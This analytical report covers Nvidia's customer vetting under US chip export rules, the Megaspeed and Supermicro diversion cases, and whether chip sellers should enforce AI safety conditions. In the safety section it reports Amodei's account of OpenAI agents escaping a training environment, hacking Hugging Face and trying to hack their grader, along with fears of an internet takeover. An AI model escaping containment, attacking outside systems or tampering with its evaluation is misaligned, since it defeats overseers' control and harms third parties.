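Sellers then went further than either. On November 26 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that companies selling Nvidia's chips had told neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. Stan (2026) notes in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that this was stricter than Nvidia's own limit. There is no evidence that Nvidia ordered the policy, and the sellers may have adopted it themselves to protect their legal position or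 their standing with Nvidia.

The same day, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The halt is weaker evidence that Nvidia was going beyond the law, because most shipments to those countries had just begun to require a license. Nvidia would have gone further than the law required only if it also stopped shipments that didn't need a license, such as servers for American companies' data centers or goods already in transit that qualified for a 30-day grace period. The report doesn't make clear whether it did. It also doesn't mention Brazil, where the same license requirement applies.

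| Reported or in force | Who set the condition | What it means for a cloud company | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 3 | Nvidia | Chinese customers may get at most 49% of its services under new contracts | *Financial Times*, five people |
| November 19 | US government | Chinese customers may get up to 12,000,000 TPP, or more if the chips are licensed | Published rule |
| November 26 | Companies that sell Nvidia's chips | No new GPUs if any will serve Chinese customers | CNBC, two people |
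| November 26 | Nvidia | No servers for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia | *Financial Times*, three people |

### Why sellers refuse lawful customers

A neocloud that rents 50 GPUs to a Chinese university is far below the threshold, and selling it more chips is legal in most countries. A distributor may still refuse because it would gain little from the sale and could lose a great deal.

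Suppose the distributor would earn $2.5 million, or 5%, on a $50 million sale of servers. If officials later decide that it knew the neocloud would exceed the threshold, they can fine it up to twice the sale price, or $100 million. A 2.5% chance of that fine would cancel out the expected profit. The distributor could also lose its right to export American technology, and employees who willfully break the law can go to prison.

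The knowledge standard should protect a distributor that checks carefully and finds nothing wrong. But the distributor might have to defend those checks years later, when officials already know how the chips were used. It would also have to estimate the computing power available to every Chinese tenant across all linked data centers, trace each tenant's ultimate parent company, and judge whether any of this was likely to change. A seller could avoid most of this work by refusing any cloud with a Chinese tenant.

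The shortage makes it even easier for distributors to refuse a customer. If another buyer will take the same servers at the same price, the distributor earns its $2.5 million either way, so even a tiny legal risk is a reason to choose the other buyer. If the shortage ends, sellers will probably become more willing to do the checks and supply neoclouds with a few Chinese tenants, because turning down a lawful customer when servers are hard to sell costs the distributor the whole profit.

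Banks have for years done something similar, which they call de-risking. They close the accounts of a whole group of customers because checking each one costs more than the business is worth. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled much of the money that Somalis in the United States sent home, closed the accounts of the companies that transferred it. No law prohibited those transfers, and families in Somalia depended on them, but the bank had decided it couldn't meet its regulator's demands at a reasonable cost.

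A company applying for a license has more protection than one seeking a distributor's approval. BIS has to give reasons when it intends to deny an application, and the applicant can respond and later appeal. If a distributor turns away a neocloud for having one small Chinese tenant, the neocloud may get no written reason and has nobody to appeal to. The government can end up with a stricter policy than the one it published, without having to defend the difference.

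### Who bears the cost

The rule is meant to hurt Chinese AI companies, many of which train their models on rented foreign GPUs, and it probably will. The sellers' stricter policy also affects Chinese companies whose computing needs are too small to concern the government. Cloud providers might also turn away a Singapore-based startup with Chinese founders to avoid the risk, even if the rule doesn't apply to it.

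Foreign cloud companies lose money too. Udinmwen quotes one reaction to Nvidia's original 51% requirement: "It will definitely hurt business." Suppose a neocloud in Japan has 2,000 B300s and rents 600 of them, or 30%, to Chinese companies, which is within Nvidia's limit. To get under the public threshold without a license, it has to take back about 380, which brought in roughly $24 million a year at $7.19 an hour. If its distributor won't tolerate any Chinese tenants, it also has to take back the other 220 and loses another $14 million a year, entirely because of the distributor's policy. The neocloud can reduce both losses by finding new tenants, though probably at lower rents, since other cloud companies are looking too.

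Cloud companies in the four Southeast Asian countries may lose deliveries even if they have never had a Chinese tenant. One executive there told the *Financial Times* that there was no guidance on how to apply for a license, and banks had halted some lending, according to *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's digest of the newspaper's report. Owners of half-built data centers still have to pay interest while they wait. Local hospitals, universities and startups that planned to rent from them may have to use an American hyperscaler, which doesn't need a license to bring in its own chips.

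American buyers have gained so far. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them first meant for data centers serving Chinese companies, and that Asian data centers are seeking American customers. Rental prices for B300s had fallen by about 7% in a month, though other owners were also adding capacity. Nvidia loses little as long as it can redirect the chips, but it would lose more in a glut. China has also threatened countermeasures.

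Smugglers may gain as well. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million ten days before the rule took effect. A Chinese company that can no longer rent those GPUs legally has more reason to pay that much, and dishonest buyers have more reason to lie to Nvidia about where its chips are going.

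## What happened when Nvidia vetted its own customers?

A buyer who plans to smuggle chips will lie about it, so Nvidia's customer checks are worth little unless they catch lies. Two cases give the best evidence of how well the checks have worked. In one, Nvidia approved Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and later cut it off. In the other, US prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Supermicro. Much of the evidence comes from sworn interviews that Jensen Huang and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave House committees in early December 2026.

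### How Megaspeed passed the review

Megaspeed applied to become an Nvidia customer in 2023. A committee aide told Teter that Megaspeed had no reported revenue at the time and that an apparent shell company had taken ownership of it only days earlier. Teter agreed that Nvidia's review "did not find any red flags", according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026).

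The lack of revenue proves little, since every new cloud company starts without any. The ownership is harder to excuse, because a transfer to a shell company days before an application is an obvious reason to ask who is behind it and where the money comes from. Nvidia may have asked and received a convincing answer. But Huang did not recall or know what checks Nvidia had done on Megaspeed, according to the Republican majority's summary of his interview, which Gioino (2026) relays in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

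Governments gave Nvidia more reasons to look at Megaspeed again. US authorities sought records on the company in late 2024, and in May 2025 BIS asked for a broad set of Nvidia's sales records, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia also knew that Commerce officials had done post-shipment checks, which are meant to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. By the summer of 2025, senior Nvidia executives had met a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss an investigation by Singapore.

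According to Teter, Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in October 2025, after Nvidia staff tried to inspect Megaspeed's Malaysian facilities. Megaspeed told them they couldn't open crates because the Malaysian government was carrying out its own inspection. Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) quotes Teter's response: "Let's block them." Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list and also blocked a Megaspeed subsidiary, Speedmatrix.

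The block shows an advantage of checks by a seller. Nvidia could stop selling to Megaspeed because it wouldn't let Nvidia's staff look in the crates, while a prosecutor would have needed evidence of a crime. But Nvidia acted about two years after approving the company, and Huang testified that Megaspeed was by then a small customer. Nvidia gave up little business by blocking it, so the case doesn't show what Nvidia would do if a large customer refused an inspection.

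### How much Nvidia inspected

Nvidia told reporters in late 2025 that its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and found no sign of diversion, meaning the movement of chips to a user or country not legally allowed to have them. Teter was more cautious under oath, saying that Nvidia's team had not physically verified every GPU at Megaspeed and could not rule out diversion that was small or happened later. It is still unclear how many sites the team visited and how many chips it counted.

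Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample instead of counting every one. Suppose a customer has 10,000 GPUs on its books and 500 are missing. If inspectors ask to see 60 GPUs, chosen at random by serial number, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one missing. If only 50 are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspectors would need to check about 600 to get back to 95%. The method works only if the inspectors choose the serial numbers and can open any crate, so Megaspeed's refusal was more than a minor inconvenience.

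According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell GPUs as a sign of smuggling. Fifty GPUs would fill six or seven servers, which a large data center could plausibly have in storage or out for repair. But if smugglers got 50 GPUs from each of 100 customers, they would have 5,000.

He also told lawmakers that chips have no built-in tracking, and that Dell doesn't know where all its laptops are and Toyota doesn't know where all its trucks are. The comparison is fair for a single graphics card, but a server with eight advanced GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and has to run in a data center. Fleet Intelligence can now estimate which country such a server is in.

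Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips, though US and Singaporean authorities are investigating it. Megaspeed says it follows US export rules. Huang testified that, to the best of his knowledge, it had not diverted chips, and told the Senate that Nvidia would keep investigating. Teter said he didn't know of any diversion "even today". If Megaspeed is innocent, Nvidia reached the right answer in its 2023 review, even if the review was careless, and in 2025 it cut off an honest customer because of an inspection that went wrong.

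### Two accounts under oath

Nvidia's two most important witnesses disagree about the block and about who was responsible for the checks.

| Question | Teter | Huang | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did Nvidia block Megaspeed? | October 2025 | Could not confirm a date | June 2025, according to an Nvidia spokesperson and the Justice and Commerce departments |
| When did Huang learn of it? | "Right away" | "Quite a bit later" | Senator Ruben Gallego accuses Huang of lying |
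| Who ran export compliance? | A "team and companywide effort" | Teter had "ultimate control" | Representative Gregory Meeks had the impression that nobody was in charge |

Huang may have forgotten a short conversation about a customer he considered small, which could explain some of this. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026), which draws on CNBC, reports only that he couldn't recall when he learned of the block. But Inquisitr quotes him making a stronger claim, "I didn't know until later." Teter recalled telling Huang that Nvidia should block Megaspeed, and said that Huang "accepted it".

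A written record would help settle the question. A bank examiner would expect the file on a closed account to include a date, a reason and the name of the person who approved the closure. Nvidia may have such a file, but Huang's own messages may not help. He routinely deletes them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

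The disagreement over the date matters because Nvidia could have kept supplying Megaspeed for another four months. An Nvidia spokesperson told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that the company had blocked Megaspeed in June 2025, "prohibiting any further sales or shipments". Teter said he was sure only of October. Nvidia might have paused shipments in June and formally listed Megaspeed in October, which would make both dates partly right. When asked where the Justice and Commerce departments had got the June date, Teter suggested officials might have read it in the press.

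### Who told whom

According to The Straits Times, Teter testified that Nvidia did not tell the US government about the block. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026) describes the same passage more narrowly, as a statement that Nvidia never told the government about a listing in June. Either way, there is no public evidence that Nvidia reported the refused inspection when it happened. BIS had asked for Nvidia's Megaspeed records five months earlier, so it would surely have wanted to know.

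Nvidia probably had no legal duty to report what it found. Export law has no general equivalent of the rule that makes banks report suspicious activity, so a customer that Nvidia blocks can try another supplier, who may not know about the problem.

The government doesn't seem to have shared much with Nvidia either. A BIS "is informed" letter formally tells a company that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says that Megaspeed was not the subject of such a letter or on the Entity List. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why the administration didn't tell Nvidia about its concerns. Officials may have been protecting their investigation. Nvidia couldn't act on suspicions it didn't know about, though BIS's request for every Megaspeed sales record was a strong hint.

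### A conflict of interest

Huang had not disclosed his relationship with Alice Huang, then a senior Megaspeed executive. He argued that it couldn't have affected whether his staff told him about the block, because nobody at Nvidia knew of the relationship. That answers only part of the concern, because a chief executive can influence how his company treats a customer even if nobody knows why he is interested.

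In 2025 Jensen Huang and Jay Puri, who runs Nvidia's worldwide sales, met a Megaspeed lawyer about Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang. She also attended, according to one of the committee's two accounts. Teter understood that senior executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and the lawyer, and then to Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS. Kessler referred him to enforcement officials, who said it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an open investigation. Teter also told Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations with BIS.

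Asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility", but also that he had acted in Nvidia's interests. A company that learns its customer is under investigation has good reason to ask questions, and the officials may have told him little worth passing on. But banking law treats this kind of contact as a serious risk. A bank that reports a customer's suspicious activity is forbidden to tell the customer, because a guilty customer could then move the money.

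YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that after Teter's call, Commerce investigators had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The call may have prompted that order, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did, and the department hasn't said who gave the order.

Nvidia eventually blocked Megaspeed, and according to Teter, Huang raised no objection. It is unknown whether the relationship delayed the block. Nvidia's checks could not have prevented such a delay, because nobody handling the account knew that the chief executive had a reason to stay out of it.

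Teter's job also created a less personal conflict, because he was in charge of checking customers but also spoke for some of them to US officials. According to *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026), Huang testified that Teter handled customer checks, export compliance and dealings with government agencies. In early 2026 Kessler sent Teter draft security conditions for selling H200s to China. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese buyers, combined their edits, and presented their position on a call with US officials. Kessler had asked for this help, and regulators often want to know whether a rule is workable.

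The chips Teter helped to sell may have received little checking after delivery. According to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), he knew of no Nvidia inspections inside China to verify where the shipped H200s had ended up. He also questioned whether it mattered if chips were diverted within China. It would matter if a license allowed Alibaba to have the chips but a military laboratory got them instead.

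### Gaps in the no-sell list

A company on Nvidia's no-sell list could still order Nvidia GPUs from a server maker that didn't know about the block. Nvidia doesn't automatically tell server makers when it adds a company to the list, Teter testified, and it may not have told those that supply Southeast Asia about the Megaspeed block.

Nvidia might still catch the order. Teter confirmed that Nvidia can see who its server makers' customers are, and accepted that it must not ship to a server maker it knows will supply a cloud company that diverts chips. But someone at Nvidia would have to compare those customers' names with the list before the servers left. The server maker could do the same check sooner if it had the list. Nvidia may hesitate to share the list because a company listed by mistake could lose every supplier at once, and might sue.

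A blocked buyer can also buy under another company's name. Nvidia caught Speedmatrix, but Teter said Nvidia began blocking entities in Alice Huang's network only in November, apparently more than a year after it blocked Megaspeed. Some of those companies may have done nothing wrong, but if Nvidia had reason to distrust them, it could have looked for them in October 2025, when it already knew who Megaspeed's executives were.

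### The Supermicro cases

Nvidia's checks worked better on some orders that came through Supermicro. Teter said Nvidia had blocked several prospective deals after looking into who would buy the servers from Supermicro, which is the check a smuggler most needs a seller to skip. These are the clearest examples in his testimony of Nvidia stopping chips before they shipped. The number and value of the deals aren't public, and neither is what Nvidia found, so the buyers may have been smugglers or just companies with poor paperwork.

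Teter said that the first concern about diversion to China he could recall hearing inside Nvidia "probably" involved Supermicro, and tentatively placed it in 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) points out that Huang was saying publicly that year that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Huang may not have heard about the blocked deals, or may have thought that a suspicion wasn't evidence. Either way, sales staff are less likely to question a buyer when their chief executive says the problem doesn't exist. By December 2026, Huang had stopped denying diversion.

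Prosecutors describe a much larger scheme, though Teter didn't think it was the one he had in mind. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, along with a Supermicro sales manager in Taiwan and an outside contractor. They accuse the three of conspiring, starting in 2024, to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and the contractor has pleaded guilty. The sales manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. They did not charge Supermicro, which Teter called a "great, great American OEM" (original equipment manufacturer).

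If the charges are true, the scheme got past checks at several points in the supply chain. Nvidia relies on server makers to know their buyers, and here one of the server maker's founders was allegedly helping the buyer. An insider knows which documents compliance staff want and can warn the buyer before an inspection. The indictment's account of dummy servers suggests that the group prepared for inspections. Nothing in the reported testimony suggests that Nvidia's checks uncovered the scheme.

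### How many chips get through

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would have about 60% of the computing power of the 100,000-Blackwell cluster in the earlier training example, though they were probably split among many buyers. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally in about three months.

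The Supermicro indictment makes the lowest estimates of chip smuggling hard to believe. Prosecutors allege that more than $510 million of servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. If a server with eight GPUs cost $350,000, that would be about 1,460 servers and nearly 11,700 GPUs. One group would have moved more chips in a few weeks than the low estimate gives for all smugglers combined in 2024. The full $2.5 billion would buy about 57,000 GPUs at the same price, but prosecutors haven't proved that all those servers went to China.

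Even an exact count of smuggled chips wouldn't show how good Nvidia's checks are. Suppose 40 smugglers try to buy GPUs in a year and Nvidia turns away 36. Four get through, and the checks have caught 90%. If only five try and Nvidia turns away one, four still get through, but the checks have caught 20%. The public would hear about four cases either way, because companies rarely announce whom they have refused. Nvidia's decision in July to drop more than half of its earlier buyers in three Asian countries doesn't help much, since nobody outside the company knows how many of those buyers were smugglers.

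Investigators can measure how well a seller catches bad buyers by trying to fool it. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a fake American company and bought a dozen sensitive items, including parts that can be used in nuclear weapons and missiles. Investigators could similarly send Nvidia and its server makers 20 orders from invented cloud companies, some with hidden owners on the Entity List, and count how many they refused. Including honest-looking companies would also show how often the checks turn away legitimate buyers.

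Such a test would still measure only how well Nvidia detects export evasion. In both cases, the task was to find hidden buyers and diverted servers. Even if Nvidia's inspectors had found every GPU in Malaysia, they would not have learned whether a tenant was training a dangerous model.

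## Should a chip seller be the one to apply safety tests?

Nvidia checks its customers to catch smugglers. If it also made sales conditional on safety, it would have to withhold chips from honest customers because their next model might be dangerous. Someone can support mandatory safety tests for AI labs and still doubt that their chip supplier should apply them, and only some of the reasons for doubt have good answers.

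### Nvidia profits when labs buy more chips

In September 2026 Nvidia and several of its largest customers publicly disagreed about how fast AI should advance. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors and could improve faster than people learn to control it. Amodei was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a training environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

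Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier lab, and labs in democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of progress. He also wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, but he didn't propose to stop training. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed him the same day. President Trump rejected a slowdown that weekend, saying that America had to stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that Amodei conceded that a limit both countries could verify might be out of reach.

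At a Goldman Sachs conference on September 10, Jensen Huang suggested that the alarm about AI served as a sales pitch. He said people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026). He wasn't replying to the plan, since Amodei's essay came out two days later.

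Huang's direct reply was more measured. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported that he thought the essay's points about safety deserved serious attention, but that its predictions weren't science and it was irresponsible for scientists to make them. On September 18 he called for companies to develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, calls this the opposite of his earlier advice that companies pause or slow down if they felt out of control. But that same week he also told companies to hold back any product that wasn't ready (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*). A few days later he said that if labs insist they can't control their products, "we have to shut the labs down" (quoted in Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia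 CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*).

These remarks are consistent if each lab is supposed to judge for itself when it is ready. Huang thinks labs can do that, since he regards the technology as "completely in our control" and says better containment would have prevented every incident so far (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*). Amodei thinks labs need to slow down together because competition pushes them to cut corners.

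Each man's position also suits his company. Bomey points out that Huang can sell more chips if AI grows quickly with few restrictions. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. These interests are a reason not to let either man decide alone how much risk is acceptable, though they don't show that either is wrong or insincere.

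A seller can enforce a rule that costs it money. Bars turn away teenagers because they could lose their licenses. During a shortage, Nvidia can also refuse one lab and lose almost no sales, because another customer will take the chips. The conflict of interest is much more serious for a condition that slows the whole industry. If such a condition cut Nvidia's expected growth next year from 75% to 50%, the company would lose about $103 billion in sales, a quarter of the $411 billion that analysts expect this year. Nvidia would then have strong reasons to set an easy test, especially if it owned shares in some of the labs it was judging. This conflict is a good reason not to let Nvidia write the test, but a weaker reason not to let it enforce someone else's, provided that somebody can punish it for cheating.

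### An order doesn't show what a lab will build

Nvidia can see from an order how many GPUs a lab wants and where they will go, but not whether the lab's next model will escape the lab's control or help someone make a virus. Megaspeed's record suggests that Nvidia has had trouble even finding out who its customers are.

An outside certificate, like the one described earlier, seems to solve this problem. Nvidia would only have to check that a buyer had one, as a pharmacist checks for a prescription, and wouldn't have to assess safety itself.

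The certificate would have to cover the developer's methods, because the models it will train on the chips won't exist yet. A lab that orders 100,000 GPUs today may use them for several years to train several generations of models. Tests of its current model would reveal little about the third model after it. Testing only finished models would also miss accidents during training, such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which Amodei says the agents even tried to hack the program grading them.

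Evaluators who work inside the lab could do better. Amodei wants them to have access much like an employee's, so that they can examine training as well as finished models and report incidents. He also wants a law that requires such evaluators, and says Anthropic has begun to work with them (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). But they would learn about a dangerous training run while it was happening, after Nvidia had delivered the chips. The lab's managers, its cloud provider or a government could act on the warning much faster than Nvidia could.

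It is also unclear who would sign the certificate. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic has acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide that a model is too dangerous. Tom's Hardware reports that the pledge Huang and the lab leaders signed in September asks each company to give an internal team the power to make sure its safety controls work. If Nvidia had to choose between strict and lenient evaluators, it would still be making a safety judgment. A certificate would therefore answer the objection about competence only if somebody other than Nvidia decided which evaluators were acceptable.

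### Large labs could write the rules for small ones

Suppose Nvidia required every customer that trains large models to be able to withdraw a dangerous one within 24 hours. OpenAI could comply, because people use its main models through its own servers. Mistral, a French developer, couldn't comply for its open-weight models, because it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The condition would keep chips from everyone who makes open models, even though it wouldn't mention those models.

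This might still be a good rule. If a model could help thousands of people attack hospitals, being unable to recall it would be dangerous. But OpenAI would also have a commercial reason to want the rule, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety or commercial interest had produced it. The Trump administration seems suspicious of the labs' motives, judging by Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, about their request for permission to slow down together.

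Companies have misused safety rules in this way before. In 1980, when a fire-safety association was considering whether to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring, American makers of steel pipe paid for about 230 people to join the association and attend its meeting, and the proposal lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a maker of plastic pipe to recover damages. The association had published rules and an open vote, both of which Nvidia lacks.

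Requiring evaluations only for very large training runs would limit the burden of their cost. If an evaluation cost $5 million per model, that would be about 0.2% of the $2.2 billion needed to rent GPUs for a run of 10²⁷ operations. The same evaluation would take a tenth of the money of a startup with $50 million, but that startup would be exempt because it couldn't come close to training such a large model.

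A developer refused chips on safety grounds would also need a way to appeal, and a late appeal might not help. If Nvidia gives the developer's 10,000 GPUs to the next customer and the appeal succeeds two months later, the developer still has to wait for more chips. Nvidia could hold the chips for up to, say, 30 days while an independent body heard the appeal. Expensive machines would then sit idle, so Nvidia might want the losing side to pay for the delay.

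Nvidia might protect open-model developers better than a committee of leading labs would. Mistral trained its Large 4 model on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nolan points out that open-weight models lower costs for the companies that build them, while the money for hardware still goes to Nvidia. Nvidia therefore has a reason to resist conditions that exclude open models, but the same reason might lead it to approve a dangerous one. Published conditions, a high threshold and quick appeals would remove most of the unfairness, but they wouldn't help much if the largest labs chose who wrote the conditions.

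### Ways around a refusal

A lab that fails Nvidia's test can try to do without Nvidia's new chips. Several of the alternatives would let it train at frontier scale, defined here as a training run of 10²⁷ operations.

| Way around | Can it reach 10²⁷ operations? | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's or Amazon's chips | Yes | Labs with a large cloud contract and time to adapt their software |
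| Rented GPUs | Yes, for about $2.2 billion | Rich labs, unless cloud companies apply the same test |
| Chips the lab already has | Yes | The five largest developers |
| Training spread across a company's own data centers | Yes, if it has enough chips | Large labs and cloud companies |
| Training over the open internet | Not yet | Volunteers and small companies |
| Better algorithms | No, but they reduce the compute needed | Everyone, though large developers may gain more |
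| Copying a leading model's answers | No, but it can produce a model a few months behind | Anyone who can question the leading model at length |

Training across many sites is now practical for big companies. In 2025 Epoch AI concluded that a lab could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites, thousands of kilometers apart, without a large increase in time or cost. That would help the lab find electricity and perhaps hide from inspectors, but it wouldn't increase the supply of chips.

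Volunteers can pool chips that no single developer controls, which would be a more direct way around a seller's refusal, but they are still far behind. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect coordinated machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10²² operations, so a run of 10²⁷ operations would be about 17,000 times larger. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the computation used in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year. At that pace, these runs would reach 10²⁷ operations in early 2028, but volunteers would then have to contribute as much computing power as a cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips.

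Better algorithms help a lab that has some chips but not enough. With Mistral's 4,000 GPUs, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take nearly nine years:

10²⁷ ÷ (4,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 278 million seconds.

In 129 days the same GPUs could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a twenty-fifth as many. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, the lab could match the larger run's performance in a little over three years, by which time frontier models would have improved. A small developer might take longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of the biggest improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

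A lab can also catch up by distillation, training its own model on a better model's answers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that Chinese labs are only months behind American ones, and that distillation is helping them keep up. A chip seller can do nothing about this, though the lab that owns the better model can try to spot customers who are copying it.

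Nvidia's refusal to sell chips would therefore be a serious obstacle mainly for newcomers, which are less likely to be the first to train a dangerous model. Even so, the lab in the earlier example, which turned down an evaluation, finished its second model almost five months late. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, five months would be worth having. But Nvidia would gain that time only if the withheld chips didn't go straight to another lab in as much of a hurry.

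### When sellers refuse together

A safety test would be much harder to avoid if Google, Amazon and AMD applied it too. But under American antitrust law, companies that agree to refuse a customer face a much greater legal risk than a company that decides to do so on its own.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without considering any justification, including some group boycotts, in which companies jointly refuse to deal with someone. In *Klor's* (1959), a small appliance shop in San Francisco alleged that a department store next door had persuaded the big manufacturers not to supply it. The Supreme Court held that this would be illegal even though the shop was too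 small for its closure to affect prices.

Later decisions narrowed the per se rule. Courts now apply it mainly when companies with market power use a boycott to hurt a competitor. AMD doesn't compete with Anthropic, so its part in a safety boycott would probably get the more lenient test. Google's part would look worse, because it sells both TPUs and its own AI models.

The closest precedent is *Radiant Burners* (1961). The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and burner makers, tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those it considered safe. It twice declined to approve one company's burner, and the utilities then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The company alleged that the tests were arbitrary and influenced by its competitors. The Supreme Court ruled that these claims, if true, described an illegal boycott. Chip sellers that demanded a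 safety certificate would be in much the same position as the utilities, so they would need objective tests that no competitor controlled.

Safety may be a weak defense even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the people at risk from an AI catastrophe are mostly not their customers. But the companies' lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

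Four paying users of AI models have already filed such a lawsuit, though against labs rather than chip sellers. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on September 18, they allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow down, which made the users' subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Huamani reports that the users don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. A chip seller's chief executive who publicly praised a competitor for refusing to supply an unsafe lab, and promised to do the same, could give a plaintiff similar evidence.

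No safe harbor, meaning a legal protection for conduct that meets set conditions, exists specifically for AI safety agreements. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves AI companies more room to work together than the debate suggests. Chip sellers could use several parts of it:

- They can jointly ask the government for a law, which the Constitution protects.
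- They can describe their plan to the Justice Department, which may reply that it doesn't intend to sue. That reply doesn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs.
- They can work through a registered standards organization. A 2004 law protects the organization from triple damages, but not the companies that take part.
- Under the Defense Production Act, they can join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defense. Companies that follow the agreement get a defense against antitrust suits. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

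The Defense Production Act offers the best protection of these, but it depends on an administration that has little sympathy for the labs' request for an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety, while Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the request as a ruse.

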